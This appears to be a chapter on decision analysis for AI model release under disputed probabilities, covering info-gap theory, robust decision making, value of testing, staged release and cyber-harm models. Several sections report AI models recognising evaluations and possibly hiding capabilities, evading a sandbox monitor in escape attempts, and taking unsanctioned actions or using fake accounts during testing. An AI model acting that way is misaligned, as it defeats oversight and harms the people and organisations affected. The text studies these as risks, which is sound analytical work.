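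One criticism of info-gap theory is that it isn't new. Under Abraham Wald's maximin principle, from 1945, the decision maker picks the option with the best worst case. Sniedovich proves that info-gap robustness is an instance of this principle. In the proof, the decision maker chooses an option and a size of error, and an opponent then picks the worst inputs within that error. The decision maker's score is the size of the error if the result still meets the requirement, and zero if it doesn't. Maximizing the worst-case score gives exactly the info-gap answer.

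The more damaging criticism is that the analysis is local. It searches outwards from the estimate and stops at the first failure, so nothing beyond that point affects the result. Sniedovich proves that robustness stays the same however large the full region of possible inputs is, provided the region extends a little past the first failure. In the release case, restricted release has a robustness of 1.88 whether *p* could plausibly reach 0.20 or 0.90. Yet the theory is meant for poor estimates, and there is no reason to expect the true value to lie near a poor estimate.

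Sniedovich illustrates this with an investor who splits a budget between two assets and needs a return of 10. If the estimated returns are 16 and 14, the most robust plan puts three fifths of the budget in the first asset, with a robustness of 7.2. If the estimates are 20 and 20, the most robust plan is an even split, with a robustness of 14.1. As the estimates shift from 10 and 20 to 20 and 10, the share of the budget that the most robust plan puts in the first asset rises from zero to 100 percent. An investor who admits that the estimates are guesses has no grounds for preferring any one of these plans.

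Sniedovich (2022), in *Review 2-2022*, adds that info-gap robustness is the same as the "radius of stability", a measure engineers and mathematicians have used since about 1962 for small disturbances around a known operating point. An option can be very robust near the estimate but fragile elsewhere.

Part of this criticism does not apply to the release case. Expected utility only falls as the inputs rise, so the search cannot miss a separate region of failure far from the estimate. The expected utility of restricted release drops below zero when *pqs* exceeds 0.012, whichever expert's estimate is the starting point. Only the distance to that limit changes, with a factor of 2.32 from expert A's estimate, 1.88 from B's and 1.66 from C's. An analyst should report the limit along with the factor, because people who reject the estimate can still use the limit.

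### Ben-Haim's reply

Ben-Haim (2010) denies that the analysis is local, because the sets keep expanding, usually without end, and the method measures how wrong the estimate can be without ever assuming that it is right. This describes the method accurately, but it doesn't address the proof that possibilities beyond the first failure have no effect.

Ben-Haim also says that info-gap theory isn't a worst-case analysis, because its sets have no known worst case. But he makes an exception for quantities with natural limits, such as probabilities. The inputs to a release decision are probabilities, so the worst case is known here. When *p*, *q* and *s* are all 1, full release is worth −4,900 and restricted release −4,940.

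His reply on maximin is stronger. To use maximin, the decision maker has to say how large the error might be. Someone who can't say may still know the lowest result they can accept, perhaps because a law or a contract sets it. Even when both methods can be used, they can lead to different choices. Suppose the developer in the release case works from expert A's estimate and believes the inputs could be wrong by a factor of 1.5. Under maximin, the developer would choose restricted release, whose worst value is 43.8, against 28 for full release. A developer who needs at least 55 would choose full release, which achieves that over a wider range of errors. Ben-Haim accepts that an observer can always describe the second choice as maximin by assuming a smaller error, but he argues that the developer isn't free to adopt that belief for convenience.

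He also cites "proxy theorems", which show that under certain conditions any change that increases robustness also increases the probability of an acceptable result. The version he gives covers decisions that vary continuously, such as how much to invest, not a choice among three release options. Checking the conditions would also require some knowledge of the probabilities, which the people who need the theorem don't have.

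### When info-gap restates a credal set

Troffaes and Gosling (2011), in *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds*, compared the methods on one problem. A customs service must decide how many animals to test in an imported herd of 250. The cost of testing rises steeply with the number tested, an undetected infection costs 10 million, and the probability that an animal is infected is known only to be very small.

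If the service can accept an expected cost of 3 million, the info-gap answer is to test 10 animals, which keeps the expected cost within that limit for any infection probability up to 0.00148. If it can accept only 0.5 million, the answer is to test 2, and the highest tolerable probability drops to 0.00021. Troffaes and Gosling then took the range from 0 to 0.00148 as given and applied maximality, which left every number of animals from 1 to 10 as an option.

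They prove that this agreement holds under fairly mild conditions. The info-gap choice at a given demand is then the same as the Gamma-maximin choice for the largest set of errors that choice tolerates, and is therefore also maximal. In the release case, restricted release tolerates a factor of 1.49 at a demand of 30. Over that set of errors, the lowest expected utilities are −34 for full release, 30 for restricted release and 0 for hold, so restricted release is also the Gamma-maximin choice.

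One of their conditions is that the best worst case among the options keeps getting worse as the error grows. The release case fails this condition at a demand of 0, because hold guarantees zero however large the error is. At a factor of 1.88, restricted release and hold tie under Gamma-maximin, while hold alone is best under info-gap.

So info-gap analysis adds little once somebody has signed off on a range, and it can even exclude an option that might be best. In the release case, it selects restricted release or hold, depending on the performance requirement, but never full release, even though full release is best if all three baselines are too high by a factor of 1.15. A credal set that allowed for such errors would keep full release among the options.

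The robustness calculation is more useful when there is no signed range, because a reviewer who won't state an upper limit for *q* may still be willing to say whether all three estimates could be too low by nearly half at once. If they easily could be, restricted release isn't safe enough for a developer who can't accept a net loss.

### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, developed robust decision making, or RDM, which searches the whole range of possibilities instead of starting from one estimate. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes RDM as a repeating cycle. The people involved agree on the goals, the options and the uncertainties. Analysts then run a computer model many times, each time testing one policy in one plausible future, and use statistical software to find the conditions under which the policy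 fails. The group uses these findings to design a better policy or to decide that the protection isn't worth its cost.

In the release case, the futures can be combinations of *p*, *q* and *s* spread evenly over their ranges.

| Option | Share of futures worth at least 0 | Share worth at least 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | 60% | 43% |
| Restricted release | 95% | 75% |
| Hold | 100% | 0% |

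RDM analysts often prefer the policy that performs acceptably in the largest share of futures. Here that criterion gives the same rankings as the common error factor, which is some reassurance that the local analysis isn't misleading. The percentages depend on how the analyst spreads the futures, just as averages over the ranges do, and they aren't probabilities.

The search for failures is called scenario discovery. A common algorithm starts with a box containing all the futures and repeatedly removes the thin slice whose removal leaves the highest proportion of failures in the box. For restricted release, the limits found earlier (*p* above 0.10, *q* above 0.15 and *s* above 0.20) form a box that contains every future worth less than zero, but only 27% of the futures inside it are failures. A tighter box, with *p* above 0.14, *q* above 0.20 and *s* above 0.28, contains 73% of the failures,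 and 81% of its futures are failures. The tighter box gives a board a better scenario to discuss, in which a capable model is easy to misuse and has leaky access controls.

The board can then revise the policy for that scenario. It could, for example, choose the earlier option of releasing to a much smaller group of partners, which performs acceptably in every future. In the next round, the analyst tests the new assumption, that the smaller release has an exposure factor of 0.02. With *p* and *q* at their highest, the value of the smaller release stays above zero until the factor passes 0.18, nine times the estimate.

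In an early application of the method, Robalino and Lempert (2000) compared four policies for cutting greenhouse gas emissions: no action, a carbon tax, subsidies for low-emission technology, and the tax and subsidies combined. Their model simulated individual producers choosing energy technologies with imperfect information, and it had 30 uncertain inputs. They kept only futures that matched the previous 50 years of economic growth and energy market shares, and in which new technologies spread no faster than the fastest on record. They searched for the most varied set of futures that met these conditions, which gave them 1,611. The combined policy did well on both the share of futures with low regret and minimax regret.

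The climate modellers could discard futures that contradicted half a century of data. An analyst of a new AI model has no such record and has to rely much more on judgement to choose the futures. Somebody still has to defend the ranges they are sampled from, so RDM doesn't avoid the problem of the missing signature. If the analyst samples the release case's own ranges and looks only at the worst result for each option, RDM approximately reproduces the lower expected utilities of the credal set.

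It adds something when the model is a simulation with no simple formula, when people can redesign the options, or when the futures differ in structure as well as in numbers. For example, half of the futures could include an arc from the dangerous capability to the benefits, and half could omit it. A credal set built on one fixed graph can't represent that dispute.

In 2026, the use of RDM in AI policy was still mostly a proposal. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends it to governments deciding which emergency capabilities to build, because a broad set of AI scenarios would require far more than they could afford. The paper suggests giving priority to capabilities that are valuable in many futures and to cheap protection against the most severe ones.

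The project proposal *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* argues that think tanks should test their policies against tens of thousands of simulated futures, and it reports no known examples of this in AI governance. The approach relies on signposts, which are observable events that trigger a prepared change of plan. The proposal acknowledges that secrecy could hide these events until it is too late to prepare. It also warns that if several think tanks adapt the same base model, their policies may all fail in the same way when reality differs from that model.

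## Deciding whether to test further, release in stages or wait

When the choice depends on a disputed probability, the developer can try to learn more before deciding. Testing takes time and can itself cause harm, so the analyst should first work out how much a test result would improve the decision.

### What a test is worth

The release case needs two more nodes, one for the decision whether to test and one for the test result. The decision whether to test comes before the release decision, like the oil prospector's, and the test result is connected as in the first section's testing example. The value of information is the expected utility of deciding after seeing the result minus the expected utility of deciding now.

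As calculated earlier, choosing with full knowledge of the capability is worth 92 and choosing without it is worth 51. A perfect test is therefore worth 92 − 51 = 41, and no test can be worth more.

Suppose a real test detects the capability in 80% of models that have it and gives a false alarm for 10% of models that don't. The probability of an alarm is 0.08 × 0.80 + 0.92 × 0.10 = 0.156. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of the capability is 0.064 / 0.156 = 0.41 after an alarm and 0.016 / 0.844 = 0.019 after a clean result.

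| Option | After a clean result (probability 0.844) | After an alarm (probability 0.156) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | **85.8** | −207.7 | 40 |
| Restricted release | 57.9 | **13.8** | **51** |
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The developer would choose full release after a clean result and restricted release after an alarm. The expected value of this plan is 0.844 × 85.8 + 0.156 × 13.8 = 74.6, so the test is worth 23.6. The developer should decide without the test if it costs more than that.

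The next table gives the value of three tests at different values of *p*, with *q* and *s* at baseline and false alarms at 10% for the two imperfect tests.

| *p* | Perfect test | 80% detection | 50% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 13 | 5.6 | 2.1 |
| 0.08 | 41 | 23.6 | 9.2 |
| 0.20 | 42.5 | 8.5 | 0.45 |

The bottom right figure is tiny because the weaker test hardly affects the choice. With *p* at 0.20, a clean result lowers the probability of the capability only to 0.122, which is still too high for full release. An alarm raises it to 0.556, just past the point where hold becomes a better choice than restricted release. Someone who is very worried about a model may therefore have less use for a mediocre test than someone who is undecided. The test with 80% detection has its highest value, 26.2, when *p* is at its switch point of 0.063.

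The analyst also has to subtract the expected harm from the test itself. In a cybersecurity test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had enabled internet access, as was its standard practice for such tests at the time. In the release case, a test with a 0.001 probability of causing serious harm would add an expected loss of 5,000 × 0.001 = 5, which is more than half the value of the test with 50% detection at baseline.

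Developers should be wary of letting AI agents decide whether to test. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) gave four models a choice between inspecting safety evidence and deploying a system immediately. A successful deployment earned 100 points, a failed one lost 150, and halting earned 0. If a problem always makes the deployment fail, inspecting first saves an average of 15 points when the probability of a problem is 10% and 105 points when it is 70%. Yet raising the stated probability from 10% to 70% increased the models' inspection rates by at most 21 percentage points. The severity of the problem had a much larger effect. OpenAI's o3 inspected in 15% of cases when severity was negligible and 89% when it was high. The models nearly always explained their decisions in terms of expected value, so their explanations were a poor guide to the weight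 they gave to probability.

### Updating the ranges after a result

If *p* and the detection rate *d* are both ranges, Bayes' theorem applies to every combination of them. With the false alarm rate fixed at 0.10, the updated probability is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + 0.90(1 − *p*)] after a clean result, and

*pd* / [*pd* + 0.10(1 − *p*)] after an alarm.

Suppose *d* lies between 0.50 and 0.90. After a clean result, the probability is lowest when *p* is lowest and *d* is highest, and highest when *p* is highest and *d* is lowest. After an alarm, it is lowest when *p* and *d* are both lowest, and highest when they are both highest.

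| Result | Lowest probability of the capability | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Clean | 0.002 | 0.122 |
| Alarm | 0.093 | 0.692 |

With *q* and *s* at baseline, an alarm rules out full release because the whole range is above 0.063, leaving restricted release and hold as options. A clean result rules out only hold.

If *q* and *s* can also vary over their full ranges, an alarm no longer rules out full release. Someone who starts with *p* at 0.02 and *q* at 0.05 would raise *p* to at most 0.155 after an alarm. They would still prefer full release because they doubt that the capability would lead to serious harm, and a capability test can't settle the dispute about *q*.

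Under minimax regret, the developer chooses restricted release after a clean result and holds after an alarm. Under Gamma-maximin, the developer holds either way, so the test is worthless. The developer holds even after a clean result because restricted release could still be worth as little as −13, if *p*, *q* and *s* are at their highest and the test detects only half of dangerous models. If the testers could show that *d* is above 0.60, restricted release would be worth more than 0 in every case after a clean result, and the developer would choose it under Gamma-maximin. So a developer who uses this rule might do better to check the test on models known to have the capability before running it on the new one.

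### When either result widens the range

A test can also make a probability less precise whatever the result, an effect called dilation that Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman analysed in 1993. This can happen when everyone agrees that *p* is exactly 0.10 and that false alarms occur 10% of the time, but the detection rate could be anywhere from 5% to 50%.

| Result | At 5% detection | At 50% detection |
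|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.105 | 0.058 |
| Alarm | 0.053 | 0.357 |

Before the test, the probability is a single number, 0.10. After a clean result it lies between 0.058 and 0.105, and after an alarm it lies between 0.053 and 0.357. Both ranges contain 0.10.

This happens because nobody knows whether an alarm is evidence for or against the capability. If the test detects 50% of dangerous models, an alarm raises the probability that the model has the capability. If it detects only 5%, dangerous models set it off less often than harmless ones, so an alarm lowers that probability slightly. At 10%, the result carries no information. For any single detection rate, the updated probabilities, weighted by how likely each result is, average 0.10. The uncertainty about *d* existed before the test, but it didn't affect the probability of the capability until there was a result to interpret.

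With *q* and *s* at baseline, restricted release is clearly best before this test, at 48.75 against 25 for full release. After either result, the range includes the switch point of 0.063, so both options are E-admissible.

*Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) points out that an imprecise model requires a choice of updating rule, and that dilation depends on that choice. The standard rule, used here, is to apply Bayes' theorem to every distribution in the credal set. A different rule could avoid dilation but would not reveal the detection rate *d*. If the testers can show that *d* is above 10%, the problem disappears, because an alarm then always raises the probability of the capability and a clean result always lowers it.

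### Models that recognise tests

The detection rate could fall below the false alarm rate if dangerous models recognised tests and hid what they could do. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that allow AI systems to be monitored are weakening. In 96% of cases in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

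Considering the possibility is not the same as behaving differently, and the analyst needs to know how often the first leads to the second. Suppose a test detects the capability 80% of the time when a model behaves normally and 5% of the time when it hides. If a dangerous model recognises 96% of tests and hides in a share *h* of those, then

*d* = 0.80 − 0.96 × *h* × 0.75 = 0.80 − 0.72*h*.

If it never hides, the detection rate *d* is 0.80, and if it always hides, *d* is 0.08. Without evidence about *h*, *d* could be anywhere between these values. That range includes the false alarm rate of 0.10, so dilation is possible.

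At baseline, the test is worth 23.6 if *h* is 0 and nothing once *h* is above about 0.68. Testing is worse than not testing if the developer assumes a detection rate of 80% when the true rate is 8%. The developer would then choose full release after a clean result, and this strategy would be worth 40, compared with 51 for restricted release without a test.

There is little public evidence about *h*. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic published little or nothing about the direction or size of awareness's effect on Mythos 5.2's behaviour. The company did report that in 43% of its automated audit transcripts, the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. This figure is closer to what the analyst needs than the 96%, but it doesn't show whether those choices made the model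 look safer. In its August report, Anthropic also listed as a limitation that such awareness might be more common than it believed.

Reading what a model writes is an unreliable way to find out whether it recognizes an evaluation. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The previous model identified evaluations 72% of the time and disclosed its awareness in 11% of interactions.

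Detection rates from older models may not apply to newer ones either. 凤凰网科技 also describes an AISI experiment in which models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. An analyst who based *d* on the earlier models would have set it too high.

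Experts can agree that a model behaved well in a test and still disagree about why. Anthropic's newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in follow-up work on the cybersecurity incident, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether the reason was better training or awareness of being evaluated. In an earlier test, AISI found no spontaneous attempts by Claude Mythos Preview or Opus 4.7 to sabotage safety research, but said it could not rule out evaluation awareness as the reason. In the network, the two explanations are different values of *h*, and the analyst should keep both until an experiment distinguishes between them.

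### Good's theorem

The standard theory holds that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. I. J. Good proved this in 1967, and Frank Ramsey had reached a similar result decades earlier. The theorem assumes a single probability distribution, updating by Bayes' theorem and a choice that maximizes expected utility. "Free" means that learning the result doesn't change the value of any outcome. Writing *E* for the possible results,

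Σ over *E* of P(*E*) × max over *a* of EU(*a* given *E*) ≥ max over *a* of Σ over *E* of P(*E*) × EU(*a* given *E*).

The left side is the value of choosing after the result, and the right side is the value of choosing before it. In the first table in this section, choosing now means picking one row and getting its average, which is 51 at best. Waiting means picking the best entry in each column and averaging those, which gives 74.6. The inequality holds because an average of maximums can't be smaller than the maximum of the averages, and the left side is larger if some result would change the choice. *The value of cost-free uncertain evidence* (2021) extends the theorem to uncertain evidence.

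Good's theorem is about expected utility, so an unlucky test result can still lead to a worse outcome. The expected utility is also based on the decision maker's own probabilities, so the theorem does not protect the developer who wrongly assumes 80% detection.

Dilation can make the theorem fail when a set of probabilities is used. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) note this conflict in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, and Bradley and Steele (2016) illustrate it in *Can free evidence be bad?* with two urns of ten marbles each. In total, ten marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin toss selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. A bet wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white.

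Before the person learns which urn the coin selected, the probability of black is exactly 0.5 and the bet has an expected value of 1. Afterwards, whichever urn it is, the probability could be anything from 0 to 1 and the expected value anything from −1 to 3. Under Gamma-maximin, the person would then refuse the bet and get 0. Someone who foresees this would pay any amount up to 1 to avoid being told which urn it is.

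The release case can produce the same behaviour with the dilating test if *p* is exactly 0.10, *q* keeps its full range, and the top of the range for *s* is lowered from 0.40 to 0.39. Without the test, the lowest expected utility of restricted release is 60 − 5,000 × 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.39 = 1.5, so restricted release is the Gamma-maximin choice. The lowest value falls to −1.4 after a clean result and to −149 after an alarm, so the choice in both cases is hold. A developer who followed this rule would give up as much as 1.5 units of utility to cancel a free safety test.

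Bradley and Steele think it is irrational to pay to avoid free evidence, but they don't think this shows that imprecise probabilities are irrational. They recommend a permissive rule of the same kind as maximality. The rule sometimes allows such payments, but they prove that it never requires them. They also note that earlier work shows that no rule for imprecise probabilities can do better on this point. The permission is still a weakness for a regulator, because a developer could cite it as a reason not to run a test.

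### Committing to a plan or deciding afresh

In the urn example, the second decision causes the trouble. Someone who could promise to take the bet whichever urn the coin selected would lose nothing by learning which it was. Philosophers call someone resolute if they adopt a complete plan and stick to it. A consequentialist, in this debate, makes each decision afresh, considering only what can still happen.

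*Partially Ordered Preferences in Decision Trees* (Kikuti, Cozman and de Campos, 2005) adapts a tree from Seidenfeld that shows the clash. The tree uses the three options from Schervish and colleagues' case against Gamma-maximin. Options *f* and *g* are opposite bets on one event, and *h* pays 0.4 either way. As before, tossing a fair coin to choose between *f* and *g* is worth exactly 0.5.

At the start, the person can pay 0.40 for *h* or for the mixture. Or they can pay 0.35, see how the coin lands, and then choose any of the three.

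| Choice at the start | Later behaviour | Lowest expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Pay 0.40 for *h* | No later choice | 0 |
| Pay 0.40 for the mixture | No later choice | 0.10 |
| Pay 0.35 and see the coin | Sticks to the plan: *f* on heads, *g* on tails | **0.15** |
| Pay 0.35 and see the coin | Decides afresh, by Gamma-maximin | 0.05 |

The best plan is to look at the coin and then take *f* or *g*, depending on how it landed. But once the coin has landed, *f* and *g* each have a lowest expected value of 0.25, so *h* becomes the Gamma-maximin choice. A consequentialist foresees this switch and pays 0.40 for the mixture, although a resolute person can place the same bet for 0.35.

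This is the same violation of independence as in the earlier section, but here it occurs over time. The rule ranks the mixture of *f* and *g* above *h* before the toss, but ranks *h* above both *f* and *g* afterwards. Ye's *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* credits Peter Wakker with showing in 1988 that this kind of reversal is a main reason why free evidence can be unwelcome under theories that reject independence.

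Ye's own principle is that more evidence is always at least as good as less for a person who is certain to follow the plan that looked best beforehand. In the release case, a developer without a test has three plans. If a test has two possible results, the developer can choose any of the three options for each result, which makes 3 × 3 = 9 plans. Three of the nine choose the same option whatever the result, so the original three plans are still available, and adding plans to a list can't make the best one worse.

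Kikuti and colleagues (2010) nevertheless take the consequentialist side, because comparing complete plans soon becomes unmanageable and a resolute person's later choices no longer reveal what they prefer at that point. They also show that the clash depends on the decision rule. Working backwards through the tree can discard an action that belongs to a plan worth keeping under Gamma-maximin, Gamma-maximax, the weighted rule and interval dominance, but not under maximality or E-admissibility. This matters little under interval dominance, because any action it discards is worse than another at every probability in the set.

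But maximality and E-admissibility can still permit several actions at the later decision, including some that make sense only if the person forgets the plan. After the person learns which urn the coin selected, both rules permit refusing the bet, although refusing it in both cases is certain to be worse in expectation than accepting it in both.

A developer can avoid most of this by writing down, before the test, which option it will choose after each result. A written plan also makes it harder to dismiss a worrying result. The plan is only a safeguard if someone other than the developer can enforce it, because a company that can rewrite its own safety policy can also rewrite the plan.

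### Releasing in stages

A staged release is a sequence of such decisions, in which each stage also serves as a test. Different stages can provide evidence about different disputed inputs.

| Stage | What the developer can learn | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | What the model can do in real work (*p*) | Mainly the developer, if containment works |
| Trusted access | Whether restrictions hold (*s*), and more about *p* | Partners, and anyone harmed by a leak |
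| Public interface | How often people attempt misuse and how often it succeeds (*q*) | Everyone, until the developer withdraws the model |
| Open weights | What people can do once they have removed the safeguards | Everyone, with no way to withdraw it |

Anthropic released its Mythos models in stages. Security firms got access first, and thezvi wrote in April 2026 that the decision about wider access would depend on how that stage went. The public release came in June with Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi estimates that about 5% of ordinary queries triggered these safeguards and went to an older model instead. He found this acceptable because without the safeguards users would have had only the older model.

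A first stage without incidents is, by itself, only weak evidence that the capability is absent. In the release case, if the capability is present, the probability of serious harm is 0.0225 over two years of restricted release, or about 0.0056 in the first six months. Six months without an incident therefore lowers *p* only from 0.08 to 0.0796. The developer has to look for signs that occur more often than serious harm, such as attempted misuse, leaked accounts and the model's success at tasks it was not expected to manage.

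To estimate the value of staging, suppose benefits and expected harm build up evenly over the two years. After six months, the developer gets a result as informative as the test with 80% detection and chooses again for the remaining 18 months. The table uses the best guesses for *q* from experts A, B and C (0.08, 0.15 and 0.22), with *p* and *s* at their baseline values.

| First six months | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
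|---|---|---|---|
| Hold, then choose | 62.6 | 55.9 | 50.1 |
| Restricted release, then choose | 76.4 | **68.7** | **61.8** |
| Full release, then choose | **79.6** | 65.9 | 53.1 |
| Full release with no way back | 68 | 40 | 12 |

For expert B, the value in the second row is 0.25 × 51 + 0.75 × 74.6 = 68.7. The first term is the value of restricted release during the first six months, a quarter of the period, and the second is the value of choosing with the test result for the rest. Holding for those six months gives up the 12.75 from restricted release.

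Holding is a better way to wait than restricted release only if the restricted release is itself expected to do more harm than good. When *p*, *q* and *s* are all at the top of their ranges, holding first is worth 16.2 and starting with restricted release is worth 1.2.

The benefits lost to delay also limit how long a test is worth waiting for. If the developer holds the model during testing and never recovers those benefits, expert B should wait for the 80% test only if it takes less than about seven and a half months. For the 50% test, the limit is less than four months. If a test would take longer, immediate restricted release is better. Waiting without a test in progress is justified only if evidence is likely to arrive from elsewhere, such as a rival's release.

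### Steps that cannot be undone

The last row of the table, for open weights, uses the same benefits and risks as a public interface for simplicity, so the only difference from the row above is that the developer can't change course. That difference makes the result worse by 11.6 for expert A, 25.9 for expert B and 41.1 for expert C.

Expert A's advice also depends on whether the developer can withdraw the model. If it can, expert A would release the model in full at once and adjust after six months, which scores 79.6. If it can't, expert A would start with a restricted release, because 76.4 is better than 68. All three experts then recommend the same first step, though they disagree about *q* as much as before.

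The reason is that a developer who starts with restricted release can still publish the weights after a clean result, having lost six months of the extra benefits. If the developer publishes first, an alarm comes too late to act on.

This argument depends on the developer learning something useful in the meantime. If the result revealed nothing about the capability, expert A would get 68 from publishing the weights immediately and 64.8 from six months of restricted release followed by publication, so waiting would lose 3.2. A developer who delays an irreversible step should therefore be able to say what evidence it expects, when that evidence will arrive, and which result would stop the release.

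## Published models of AI release decisions and what drives their results

The numbers in the release case are invented, so a developer facing a real decision needs estimates for a real AI model. Two published models estimate the harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks. In a third, the release date is a move in a contest between attackers and defenders. A fourth is for deciding, based on logs, whether to approve a change to an AI agent already in use. All four appeared between December 2025 and October 2026, and each omits something a full decision network would contain.

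### A harm limit for cyberattacks

The July 2026 model by Anterola and colleagues is the closest of the four to the release case. For each of ten kinds of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the share that succeed and the average loss per success. They then multiply the result by an exposure factor that depends on the release condition and equals 1 for a public interface.

Their figures for phishing start from 80 million attempts a year, of which 10% succeed and cost $10,000 each. They assume that a public model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, the first of Anthropic's Mythos models, would add 20% more attempts, and that 12% of the added attempts would succeed. The added harm is

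0.20 × 80 million × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion a year.

The ten kinds of attack total $67.9 billion a year. Anterola and colleagues compare this with a reference level of $1 billion, taken from California's SB 53. Dividing the reference level by the total gives the exposure limit of about 1.5% mentioned earlier.

All these figures are proportional to one input, the world's yearly losses from cybercrime without AI. The central estimate for that input is $500 billion, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

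| Release condition | Added harm if baseline losses are $100 billion | $500 billion | $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Public interface | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Public interface with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Trusted access | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
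| Internal use | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

As a decision network, this model has one decision node with five options, chance nodes for attempts, successes and losses, and a value node that counts only harm. Because the calculation leaves out benefits, it can't rank the options usefully, but it can serve as a ceiling of the kind Ronald Howard proposed.

The ceiling is a poor match for the model because SB 53's $1 billion threshold applies to damage from a single incident, while the model adds up a year of mostly small frauds and thefts. A public release could exceed the ceiling many times over without causing one incident that qualifies as catastrophic under the law. An analyst also can't use the $67.9 billion to estimate *q* in the release case, because that case counts only single large incidents.

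Within the model, the verdict against public access holds across the whole range of baseline losses. It also holds in a test of the assumption that defenders gain nothing from AI. Anterola and colleagues calculate that if defensive AI cancelled all the added harm from the two least skilled groups of attackers, about $18 billion in added harm would remain, or $3.65 billion with baseline losses at their lowest.

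The central estimate is lower than it could be because the higher success rates are applied only to the attacks that AI adds, as if existing attackers did not use AI. If existing attackers in the three less skilled groups achieved the same rates, the added harm from phishing would be $35 billion instead of $19 billion, and the total would be about $164 billion.

### Why the trusted-access result is weaker

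Trusted access stays below $1 billion at every level of baseline losses in the table, so changing that input doesn't change the result. Errors in the exposure factors could reverse it. Anterola and colleagues call these factors their own uncited priors and treat them as targets for an audit, because nobody has measured how well access controls exclude each kind of attacker. At the central baseline, the verdict reverses if the true factors are all 3.2 times the assumed values. At the highest baseline, it reverses at 1.6 times.

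Their figures also allow a separate switch point for each group of attackers, with the other groups held at their assumed exposure:

| Attackers | Added harm with public access | Assumed exposure under trusted access | Exposure at which the total reaches $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-skill, high-volume | $26.4 billion | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| Business fraud, and ransomware against small firms | $23.3 billion | 0.5% | 3.4% |
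| Ransomware and data theft against large firms | $18.0 billion | 0.9% | 4.7% |
| Elite and state groups | $0.25 billion | 4.5% to 9% | Not reached |

The third group causes about a quarter of the harm from a public release but half of the harm from a release under trusted access, because its members are better at posing as legitimate customers. An auditor with limited time should first find out how often such a group could get an account.

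In the model, leakage also limits what better controls can achieve. Each exposure factor is the product of four things (who gets access, how much capability they get, how fast they can use it and how often monitoring misses them) plus a separate term for leakage, so exposure can never fall below the leakage term. If 2% of the public level of misuse came through stolen accounts or a stolen copy of the AI model, no improvement in screening or monitoring would bring the total below $1 billion at the central baseline.

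### A trigger that one success can set off

Anterola and colleagues also propose a trigger for extra safeguards, based on how often a model completes the 32-step simulated network attack described earlier. The trigger is met when the lower end of the exact binomial confidence interval for the completion rate is above zero. They chose a confidence bound so that the result would not depend on a single lucky run.

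The bound doesn't achieve this, because the lower end of that interval is above zero whenever there is at least one success, however many trials there are. One success in ten trials, for example, gives a lower end of 0.0025. The rule is therefore the same as "at least one success", and it becomes easier to trigger as testers run more trials. A model that completes 1% of its attempts has a 10% chance of triggering it in ten trials and a 63% chance in a hundred. Anterola and colleagues require testers to fix the number of trials in advance, which stops a developer from choosing it after seeing the results.

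A stricter rule could require the lower end to exceed 5%, which takes three successes in ten attempts. They rejected such thresholds because someone would have to defend the chosen figure. They preferred to ask only whether a model had completed the whole attack, since no model before 2026 had done so.

The harm calculation gives the trigger little support. A model that never completes the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion a year in harm on a public interface, because most of the harm comes from attacks that need far less skill. A developer who took the $1 billion reference seriously would have to restrict models well before the trigger was met. Anterola and colleagues accept that the trigger has to be justified separately, as a sign that capability has entered a new stage.

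### GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI faced this decision and chose differently. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but gave access only to selected partners. About two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex (Buntz, 2026, *How OpenAI's recently released GPT-5.5 stacks up with Anthropic's gated Claude Mythos*).

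OpenAI had a written threshold for cyber capability. It classified GPT-5.5 as having reached that threshold and responded with safeguards, a trusted-access scheme and a published evaluation. Anthropic held its model back even though it had no formal rule, having dropped its unfinished cyber threshold in February. A threshold like OpenAI's determines when safeguards apply, but not which release option to choose.

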